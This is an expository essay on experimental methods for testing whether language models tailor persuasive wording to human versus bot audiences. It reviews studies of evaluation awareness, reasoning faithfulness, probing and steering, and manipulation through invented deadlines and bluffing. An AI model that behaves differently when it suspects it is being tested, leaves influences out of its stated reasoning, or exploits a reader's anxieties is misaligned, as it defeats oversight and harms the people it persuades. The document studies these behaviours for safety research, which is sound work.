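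A model rater's scores also need to be checked against human ratings in each of the four groups. If the rater detects urgency more easily in long, formal messages and the persuader writes more formally to bots, the rater's mistakes will look like an effect of the audience.

### Rates and repeated messages

Uses of "you" need to be counted per 100 words because messages differ so much in length. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the language models' persuasive messages were about four times as long as those of human persuaders. Length can also differ between audiences. If a persuader writes 20 words with one "you" to a bot and 200 words with four to a person, the total is four times as high for the person, but the rate per 100 words is 5 for the bot and 2 for the person.

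Rates for single messages can also mislead, since a two-word message such as "Your choice" scores 50. Dividing the total uses of "you" in a conversation by the persuader's total words avoids this.

It also gives each conversation one number, which matters because messages in the same conversation are not independent. A persuader that starts writing "you" tends to continue, and a partner who talks about personal problems prompts more "you" throughout. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) measured how closely speakers matched each other's language. The variance between conversations was 1.101 when one speaker was an AI and 0.020 when both were human. After a turn with little matching, conversations between people tended to recover, while those with an AI stayed near where they had started.

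The cost of ignoring this is easy to calculate. If each conversation has *m* messages and two messages from the same conversation have a correlation of *r*, the number of messages overstates the amount of evidence by a factor of

> 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. A sample of 1,000 messages from 100 conversations therefore carries about as much information as 270 independent messages, and treating all 1,000 as independent gives standard errors about half their correct size.

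The choice of partners raises a similar problem. Conversations with 100 people sample human behaviour fairly widely, but 100 conversations with one scripted bot show only how the model treats that bot. The model might say "you" far less often to a bot with terse, formal rules than to a chatty one. The experiment should include several bots if its conclusion is meant to cover bots in general.

### First messages and replayed turns

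If the persuader writes first, its opening messages under the same label ("person" or "bot") should be similar whether it is actually facing a person or a bot. A difference larger than chance would produce means that something else has leaked into the prompt, perhaps a line of text from the participants' chat window. If there is no such difference, the experimenter can compare openings between the two labels to measure the effect of the stated identity alone.

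Later messages need another method. The experimenter can take a recorded conversation, stop it just before one of the persuader's turns and have the model write that turn many times under each label. The partner's words are identical in every version, so the partner can't react to the label. Blevins and colleagues used this kind of replay to measure matching, and Huang used it to compare real and simulated users.

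The experimenter can also keep the label the same and replace the partner's last message. The persuader might answer a purchasing bot's "State refund terms" in one version and a commuter's "can i get my money back if i lose my job??" in another. A third version could ask the commuter's question in formal prose. If the persuader writes "you" as often in the third version as in the second, it is responding to what the commuter asked rather than the casual style.

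Replay has its own weakness, because the transcript includes messages the persuader wrote under only one of the labels. Models tend to continue in the style of the existing text, so the new turns under the two labels may be more alike than they would have been in separate conversations. Replaying transcripts from all four groups would show how much the earlier label still affects the new turns.

Some researchers instead adjust statistically for the partner's last message. In *Out of sync* (2026), students worked for five weeks with an AI teammate that was either supportive or questioning. The students' language differed between the two even after controlling for the content of the message they were answering, which suggests that they responded to the teammate's role as well as to its latest words. But the supportive teammate scored 83.2 for positive tone and the questioning one 49.8, and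 students had read all their teammate's earlier messages, so those messages could also have affected how they wrote. Replay gives a clearer answer because it keeps the whole history fixed.

The replayed messages should come from real people where possible. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that when a person became more sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with the model more, the model became more sycophantic in its next turn. When a simulated user did the same, the model became less sycophantic.

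### Experiments with live people

The crossed design requires the experimenter to lie to the persuader, but not to the participants. Participants can know that they are talking to an AI, that it will try to persuade them and that its instructions vary. The experimenter only has to wait until afterwards to explain that the study is about wording, since people who knew might start to watch for the word "you".

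Experiments on how people react to labels usually have to deceive the participants. An article from Stanford (2025) describes four experiments on how people respond to opposing political arguments. Everyone read the same message, but the researchers told some readers that people had written it and others that an AI had. Whoever wrote it, the researchers misled at least one group. The design is otherwise a good model for testing a label, because the text can't differ between the groups.

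In the crossed design, the people whose persuader is told they are bots need the most care. If a model holds back with people because it could hurt them, it may stop holding back with this group, even though real people are reading its messages. The topic should be one where bad advice does little damage, and a filter or a supervisor should be able to stop a message before it arrives. Participants should also be free to leave without losing their payment.

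Protections for participants can interfere with the measurement. For example, an instruction not to invent deadlines also suppresses one of the urgency cues that the experimenter wants to count. Replay can avoid this problem. People have a harmless conversation with a restrained persuader, and the experimenter later uses the transcript to generate less restrained replies that only the raters read. Replay can't show how a person would have answered those replies.

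Chakraborty and colleagues note that manipulating discussions in existing online communities can raise ethical and operational concerns. They began with simulations based on Reddit discussions, then ran their experiment with people on a purpose-built platform.

### The closest word counts so far

A non-exhaustive search found no further studies that count address, urgency or framing in a model's persuasive messages to both bots and people. The closest studies lack at least one part of this design.

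*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of second-person pronouns on Reddit and on Moltbook, a copy of Reddit where AI agents write the posts. The data covered five communities with the same topics on both sites over two weeks in January and February 2026, with 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit. The table shows how often "you" and related words appear per 100 words.

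| | AI agents on Moltbook | People on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Comments | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The agents used "you" about twice as often as people did in posts, but there was almost no difference in comments. The most active 1% of Moltbook's authors produced 47.7% of its content, so a few writers could have distorted the averages. Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a limit on each author's contribution, and the differences between the platforms generally remained.

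Comparing agents with people changes the writer as well as the audience, so it can't show how one model adapts to its audience. Most of the texts also weren't written to persuade anyone. But the comparison does show how much the format matters. Comments usually answer somebody, and people on Reddit used "you" more than three times as often in comments as in posts. That gap is larger than the gap between agents and people in either format.

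Covas and Hidalgo Toledo kept the writers the same and changed only who was supposedly watching their debates, which comes closer to testing the label. Telling the models that researchers were evaluating them made their vocabulary more varied, while telling them that researchers were only listening made their messages longer. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo take this as evidence that models respond separately to being heard and to being judged. Text length may explain part of the pattern, because they measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and this ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer and repeats common words. The study didn't measure address, urgency or framing.

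The PsyPost article *artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* describes a study of power and social status that counted pronouns in language models' conversations and had the models continue persuasive dialogues. The article doesn't report a comparison between bots and people.

### How far tests with artificial targets carry over

The crossed design needs real people, who are expensive to recruit, so researchers will keep testing persuaders on artificial targets. Two 2026 studies suggest that results from these tests often don't carry over even to other artificial tests.

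*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published methods of testing persuasion on the same fifteen models. In one method, the model tries to get a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for money, and in a third, it rewrites a text to make it more convincing. Seven of the methods need a target to persuade, and GPT-4.1 mini played that role in all seven.

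The researchers ranked the fifteen models by each method and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Eight of the methods gave consistent results when the researchers split the test items in half. The average correlation between these eight was only 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. For the five frontier models, the average was 0.00, so which of them ranked as most persuasive depended largely on the test.

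Refusals account for part of the disagreement. The main analysis scored refusals as zero, the same as failed attempts. Excluding refusals raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the change came from a few models that refused an entire task. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick the target into saying a codeword.

Models can also decline a task without saying so. In one method, models were told to write paragraphs supporting false claims, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the typical model. Counting only the paragraphs that supported the claim changed this method's average correlation with the other methods from −0.26 to 0.38. A model that could manipulate very well can therefore score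 low because it declines to.

Refusals can also distort counts of wording. A model might refuse more often when its prompt labels the target as human. The remaining messages in that group would then come mainly from the milder tasks, and they could contain fewer urgency cues even if the model wrote no differently on any task. Experimenters should report refusals for each of the four groups and compare wording only on tasks the model accepted under both labels.

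The study gives mixed evidence on how much the choice of artificial target matters. The researchers repeated two of the methods on 20 items each with a Claude model as the target, and the new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83. But the test about eating meat used two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the rankings from the two had a correlation of −0.30. Each model had only 40 conversations with each simulated person, so some of that disagreement is noise. Still, the target's resistance may affect the ranking more than which model plays the target.

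Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) reached a similar result for manipulation in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. Five of the environments were bargaining over tokens, sharing a common fund, arguing for false claims in a debate, answering a scripted buyer's questions about a product, and rating candidates on a committee. In each of these five, they ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when its instructions permitted it. The average rank correlation across the ten pairs of environments was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales task.

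Six models are very few for estimating a rank correlation. Dementaviciute and colleagues put the standard error of a rank correlation near zero at about 0.27 for their fifteen models, and the same formula gives about 0.45 for six. The correlation between any two environments is therefore not very informative, but an average so close to zero makes a strong general tendency to manipulate unlikely.

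Zaman and colleagues also varied the models' instructions, their rewards and the difficulty of the task. (They call the instructions "framing", by which they mean telling the persuader whether it could manipulate, not how it presented a choice.) Difficulty had the largest effect in the debate, sales and committee tasks, where models could distort facts. Instructions and penalties mattered more in bargaining and the common fund, where models could misstate their interests or take more than their share. In the sixth environment, a model sorts emails under a hidden instruction to bury some of them. The researchers correctly predicted that instructions and penalties would matter more there too.

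Their main statistical support for this division is weaker than it looks because of the problem with repeated messages. It uses 36 combinations of a model and an environment, but these cover only six environments. When the analysis accounts for this, the *p*-value is 0.106, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Neither study used people as targets or told models that they were facing people, and neither counted direct address. Most of the scores measured success or choices, such as the size of a donation or the share of false answers. These studies can't show whether a model writes differently to bots, but they do show that changing the task can alter the results even when every target is artificial.

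The effect of audience could be stable even if the rankings are not, because the crossed design compares each model with itself. Every model might use "you" twice as often with people as with bots, even if a different model ranked first on each task. A developer could then estimate the rate with people by doubling the rate from a bot test. To find out whether the ratio is stable, researchers would have to test several models on the same tasks with both people and bots.

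## When a change of wording counts as strategy

Suppose the crossed design shows that a persuader writes "buy today" more often when its prompt describes the commuter as a person. The stated identity then caused the change, but the persuader might just write that way to people, without choosing the words for their effect.

### Habit, feedback and strategy

Language models learn from text that addresses people differently from machines. Adverts say "you" and set deadlines, while messages between programs mostly contain prices and codes. A model could repeat this pattern out of habit whenever the prompt mentions a person, without choosing the wording to be more persuasive.

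The persuader can also change its wording in response to the commuter's replies. It may press harder if the commuter objects, or write casually if the commuter does.

The wording is strategic if the persuader chooses it because it expects those words to work on this audience. Under the behavioural definition of belief, this requires only that the persuader holds information about what works on whom, and that changing that information would change the message.

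The table shows what each explanation predicts in three experiments.

| | The label changes from "bot" to "person" but the replies stay the same | The persuader has nothing to gain | "Buy today" stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | The wording changes from the first message | The difference between audiences remains | The persuader keeps writing it |
| Feedback | The wording stays the same | Style matching remains, but pressure after objections fades | The persuader changes its approach after seeing the replies, under either label |
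| Strategy | The wording changes if the persuader expects people and bots to respond differently | The difference disappears | The persuader drops it for the audience on which it fails |

An experimenter can separate habit from strategy by removing the incentive to sell while keeping the task the same. Changing only the label that tells the model whether it faces a person or a bot can't separate them, because both predict a change in wording. The model should write an advert in both versions of the experiment, with only the definition of success changed, for example from the number of sales to the accuracy of the advert. If one version asked it to explain the tickets instead of selling them, it might stop mentioning deadlines only because explanations rarely contain any.

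Suppose a model scored on sales puts an urgency cue in 30% of its opening messages to people and 10% of those to bots. When it is scored only on accuracy, the figures are 12% and 8%. The gap falls from 20 points to 4, so most of it depends on the incentive. The remaining 4 points could be habit. The lower overall rate of urgency cues doesn't fully explain the smaller gap, because the ratio between the two audiences also falls, from 3 to 1.5.

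Once a tactic has failed, a change of wording could be either strategy or a reaction to the reply, so the two are hard to tell apart. An experimenter can separate them by telling the persuader something before it writes anything, for example that deadlines drove away earlier human customers but made no difference to bots. A strategic persuader would then leave deadlines out of its first message to a person, while one that only reacts to replies would have no reply to react to yet. If the model instead took the information as an instruction to avoid deadlines, it should drop them with bots as well.

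Models respond to incentives in other tasks, such as Ballestero and colleagues' naming questions and Zaman and colleagues' bargaining games. Neither study tested whether an incentive widens the difference between messages to people and to bots.

Experimenters can also test a suspected motive by replacing one fact. *Why Did My Model Do That?* studied a scenario in which Kimi K2.5 writes a funding email and comes across a document about surveillance. The model reported the surveillance in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers replaced the document's contents with something mundane. When the contents were positive, the model cited the document to strengthen the email. The same method would work for persuasion. If a persuader adds a deadline after reading that a customer "gets anxious about missing out", the experimenter can replace that detail with the customer's favourite colour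 and see whether the deadline disappears.

### Written reasoning that names the audience

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A note such as "This is a person, so a deadline will work" is good evidence of strategy only if it influenced the message. The same is true of Gemini's private plans for betrayal in So Long Sucker.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning by the path that information takes:

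> prompt → reasoning → answer

The reasoning has to be sufficient, meaning it largely determines the answer. It has to be complete, meaning nothing relevant in the prompt affects the answer except through the reasoning. It also has to be necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. For the ticket seller, an experimenter could change "This is a person" to "This is a bot" in the note and let the model continue. If the model still uses the deadline, the note probably had little to do with that choice.

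A model's reasoning often leaves out things that influenced its answer. To test for this, researchers commonly put a hint in the prompt, find the cases where it changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. A label that describes the partner as human is also part of the prompt. If models acknowledge the label as rarely as they did the hint, their reasoning could mention it for fewer than 20 of every 100 messages it influences.

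Other results give more reason to trust a model's written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what the model does next. However, a sales message for a rail ticket is easy to write without any reasoning, so the reasoning that comes with one may be less reliable than the working for a hard maths problem. Reasoning can also predict a message without causing it, if both follow from the same prompt.

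*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a model receives a preference cue, such as from the user or from a software tool. A persuader might therefore mention an explicit label in its reasoning but not the spelling mistakes that led it to treat its partner as a person. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. A model's reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out an important factor.

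### Internal representations of the partner

Researchers can also look inside the model for information about its partner. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can use a linear probe to look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a distinction such as whether the partner is a person.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained the words "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The direction is the average difference in activations:

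> *v* = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

The probe gives a new prompt a high score if the prompt's activations point in this direction. The researchers tested it on six open models, using pairs that each contained a real conversation from WildChat and a question from an honesty test. At each model's best layer, the probe scored the real conversation higher in more than 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. At several other layers, it did worse than chance.

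The probe may not isolate the distinction a study of persuasion needs, because its two phrases differ in two ways. "Real user" suggests a person and ordinary use, while "AI evaluator" suggests a machine and a test. The probe's direction could represent either distinction or a mixture of them. Adding prompts about a human evaluator and an AI user would separate the two.

A model may not use a representation that researchers find in it, so they test this by adding the direction to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the "AI evaluator" side and had a judge model rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. The average rating rose by about 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Without steering, the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted the judge's rating, with correlations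 below 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction predicted it about as well.

A direction that works well as a probe may work poorly for steering a model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that in one Gemma model, a direction for truthfulness separated true from false statements with a score of only 0.596, where 0.5 is chance, yet steering along it changed the model's behaviour. The directions that worked best as probes had almost no effect when used for steering. If steering with a "human partner" probe left a persuader's wording unchanged, the model could still be using information about its partner in some other form.

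Steering can change how a model sounds. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models towards states such as interest or impulsiveness, then had another model judge which of two replies sounded more interested or impulsive. The judge's accuracy rose with steering strength in 30 of 32 combinations of model and state. The steering targeted the model's own states, not its representation of the user. Heidari and colleagues did target the representation of the partner, but they rated awareness of a test and didn't count uses of "you" or mentions of deadlines. Combining the two designs would show whether changing the model's representation of its partner changes its register.

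Even a positive result from steering would not establish strategy, because a habit of writing "you" to people also requires some internal signal that the reader is a person. Heidari and colleagues tested earlier versions of two Olmo models and found that a distinction between real users and evaluators was present in both before any chatbot training. The models could have learned this distinction from ordinary text, which makes habit quite plausible. An experiment would have to combine steering with a change of incentive to tell whether the persuader uses the signal to achieve its goal.

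### How often models recognise a test

Researchers use the same methods to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Researchers usually measure stated awareness by having a judge model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks such as "This appears to be a test". They use probes to look for unstated awareness.

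A small project at the UK AI Security Institute, *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, studied models trained to believe that they should add type hints (notes about the kind of data a variable holds) when someone is evaluating their code. Extra type hints then show that a model suspects a test, even if it doesn't say so. The models learned this link between tests and type hints from documents, so a habit can depend on a belief about the audience even when there is no one to persuade.

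The highest recent rates come from Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They compared six models in a safety test and in comparable real use, taking the real use from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the rates for both settings. The table below also includes rates from Heidari and colleagues, from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, from the review *where we are on evaluation awareness* and from *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings.

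| Models and setting | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six models in a safety test | Stated | 57.0–83.7% |
| The same six in real use | Stated | 4.6–23.5% |
| Six open models on honesty questions | Stated, including weak hints | 0.2–6.1% |
| 15 reasoning models given preference cues | Stated | Under 5% in 11 of them |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits | Stated | 10–15% |
| Claude Mythos Preview in behavioural tests | Internal activations | About 29% |

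No single figure describes "evaluation awareness in language models" because the rates vary widely with the model, the test and how strict the judge is. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt.

Evaluation awareness seems to be rising. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models and found that awareness increases with model size. Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes a large increase in Google's newest model. Stated awareness also roughly doubled between two versions of a model that differed only in about three weeks of extra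 reinforcement learning, according to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that the model had looked safer because it recognised tests. But suppressing a feature can have other effects, and a model that no longer notices suspicious content might behave worse for that reason alone.

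Other studies find little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1%. This gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and how often it complies when it doesn't. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8.

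Hsu and Arnesen's results may explain some of the disagreement. Their test measured whether a model follows warnings encountered during a task. Infobae reports that the success rate was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified what the test measured, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick and ignored it.

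These figures alone could mean that the models guessed wrong in the harder cases, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompt. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially and naming an incorrect one lowered it. A model's belief about what the test measures therefore seems to matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately match the real ones and that six models are a small sample.

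### How an artificial partner can reveal a test

Synthetic data, inconsistent answers from software tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour can all reveal a test, according to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026). A scripted bot can easily supply such clues by repeating an objection word for word or ignoring a question that any real customer would answer. Simulated users write more naturally, but one that never changes the subject and asks a neat question in every other message might still look artificial.

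*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a model's awareness that it is being tested depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks. So a commuter who spends twenty messages discussing a ticket they don't intend to buy could reveal the test, even if their spelling looks natural.

A model that treats a conversation as a test could write more mildly or more manipulatively than it would to people. If it treats the conversation as a test of manipulation, it may drop invented deadlines that it would have used on a real customer. If it treats the conversation as a test of persuasive skill, or as one in which no real person can be harmed, it may apply more pressure. Gemini's higher rate of manipulative cues with simulated participants in the DeepMind study fits the second possibility, but it also fits the simpler explanation that those participants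 objected more.

This also complicates the crossed design, because the label "bot" describes the partner but may also suggest a test, and either could explain its effect. Describing the bot as a customer's purchasing agent would help, since such a bot has an ordinary reason to take part in the conversation. The experimenter could also use Hsu and Arnesen's method of stating a purpose for the conversation, telling some persuaders that it measures honesty and others that it measures sales. If the stated purpose changes the number of deadlines more than the partner's label does, much of the apparent adaptation to an audience is a response to being tested.

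Replaying real conversations is a further safeguard. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers report that models showed evaluation awareness about as often in simulations of real use as in real use itself. Traditional tests did not match real use in this way.

### A system built to adapt

A system can adapt to its opponent without suspecting that it is being tested. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes a system designed to fit its framing to each opponent. The system competed in GLEE, a contest of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games against people and AI systems. Fixed formulas set its numerical moves, such as the price, and the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash writes the accompanying messages.

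The system keeps a profile of whether the opponent relies more on evidence or intuition, and which of five moral themes they favour: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. It then chooses a theme for its own message by Thompson sampling, a method that balances using themes that have worked with trying others that might work better. For each theme, the system estimates the success rate and how uncertain that estimate is. Before each message, it draws a random value for each theme from the range these estimates suggest, and uses the theme with the highest value. If loyalty has worked in 6 of 10 attempts and care in 3 of 10, the values will usually be near 0.6 and 0.3, so the system will choose loyalty over care most of the time but still try care occasionally.

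Some of the messages show the effect. When an opponent called its offer "a fair split", the system replied that "calling a 70% share 'fair' undermines the integrity of this negotiation". When another appealed to "industry standards and market conditions", it answered with "industry valuation data". Arnold calls this counter-framing, because the reply uses the opponent's own terms to argue against the offer.

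The prompt given to Gemini describes the players only as "two AI/human agents", so the label doesn't indicate whether the opponent is a person or a bot. The part of the system that chooses the theme also has no information about whether anyone is watching. It does have a record of what has worked, in some cases on this particular opponent, and changing that record changes the message. The framing is therefore strategic in the sense used here, even though the strategy is a short record-keeping procedure that anyone with the code could inspect.

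It is less clear whether the adaptation helped. In the persuasion games, where a seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer doesn't, Arnold classified 9,337 of the system's messages by their main theme. Buyers bought after 65.8% of loyalty messages and 30.9% of care messages. But half of the care messages were honest advice *not* to buy, and a buyer who followed it counts as a failure in the analysis. Among sales pitches alone, the rates were 68.4% for loyalty and 49.8% for care. Evidence-based messages also did better than intuitive ones, at 62.4% against 44.1%. In negotiation, where a price had already been proposed, buyers and sellers accepted between 2.8% and 5.1% of offers, with no significant difference between themes.

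These are correlations. The system chose its themes partly from earlier results, so a theme could look effective because the system used it in games that were already going well. Arnold notes that only an experiment with randomly assigned frames could show that the frame caused the purchase, and that the analysis doesn't directly measure how much the messages adapted to opponents. The system finished 55th of 198 teams.

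### Tailoring and manipulation

There is a good case that tailoring a message to its reader is not a fault. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a child and to a colleague, and o4-mini was probably right to spell out more of the working for a weaker model. A commuter who says they might lose their job should hear about refunds first. Sending everyone the same message would suit some readers better than others, so it isn't neutral either.

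A persuader could also use the same detail against the commuter, reasoning that someone worried about money is easy to hurry and telling them that the price goes up tonight. Both messages are equally tailored to the reader. But the refund message helps the commuter judge the offer, while the price message exploits their anxiety, so only the price message is manipulation under Jones and Bergen's definition.

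Moral framing is harder to classify. The fact that the rail company employs local people is relevant to someone who cares about local jobs, so stressing it can be honest even if the persuader chose it for that reader. In the GLEE games, however, loyalty had no bearing on the product's quality. When the system bluffed about a poor product, buyers still bought after 73.5% of its loyalty messages. The players had entered a game whose rules allow bluffing, which is a real defence, but it doesn't extend to a rail customer who has agreed to no such rules.

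One useful test is whether the message would still work if the persuader explained why they chose the words. "I put the refund terms first because you mentioned your job" passes, but "I gave you a deadline because you sounded anxious" doesn't. The test is imperfect because a harmless compliment may also lose its charm when explained. It also applies to only one message at a time. If a campaign tells each voter only the true facts most likely to persuade them, every message might pass, yet voters would find it hard to notice what the campaign had told everyone else.

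Experimenters could test for harmful tailoring by running the same conversation twice, changing one of the customer's lines from "I'm bad at saying no" to "I'm bad at remembering names", and having raters count the urgency cues in the persuader's next message. If the persuader uses more of them after the first line when it is judged on sales, but not when it is judged only on accuracy, it is exploiting the customer's difficulty saying no.
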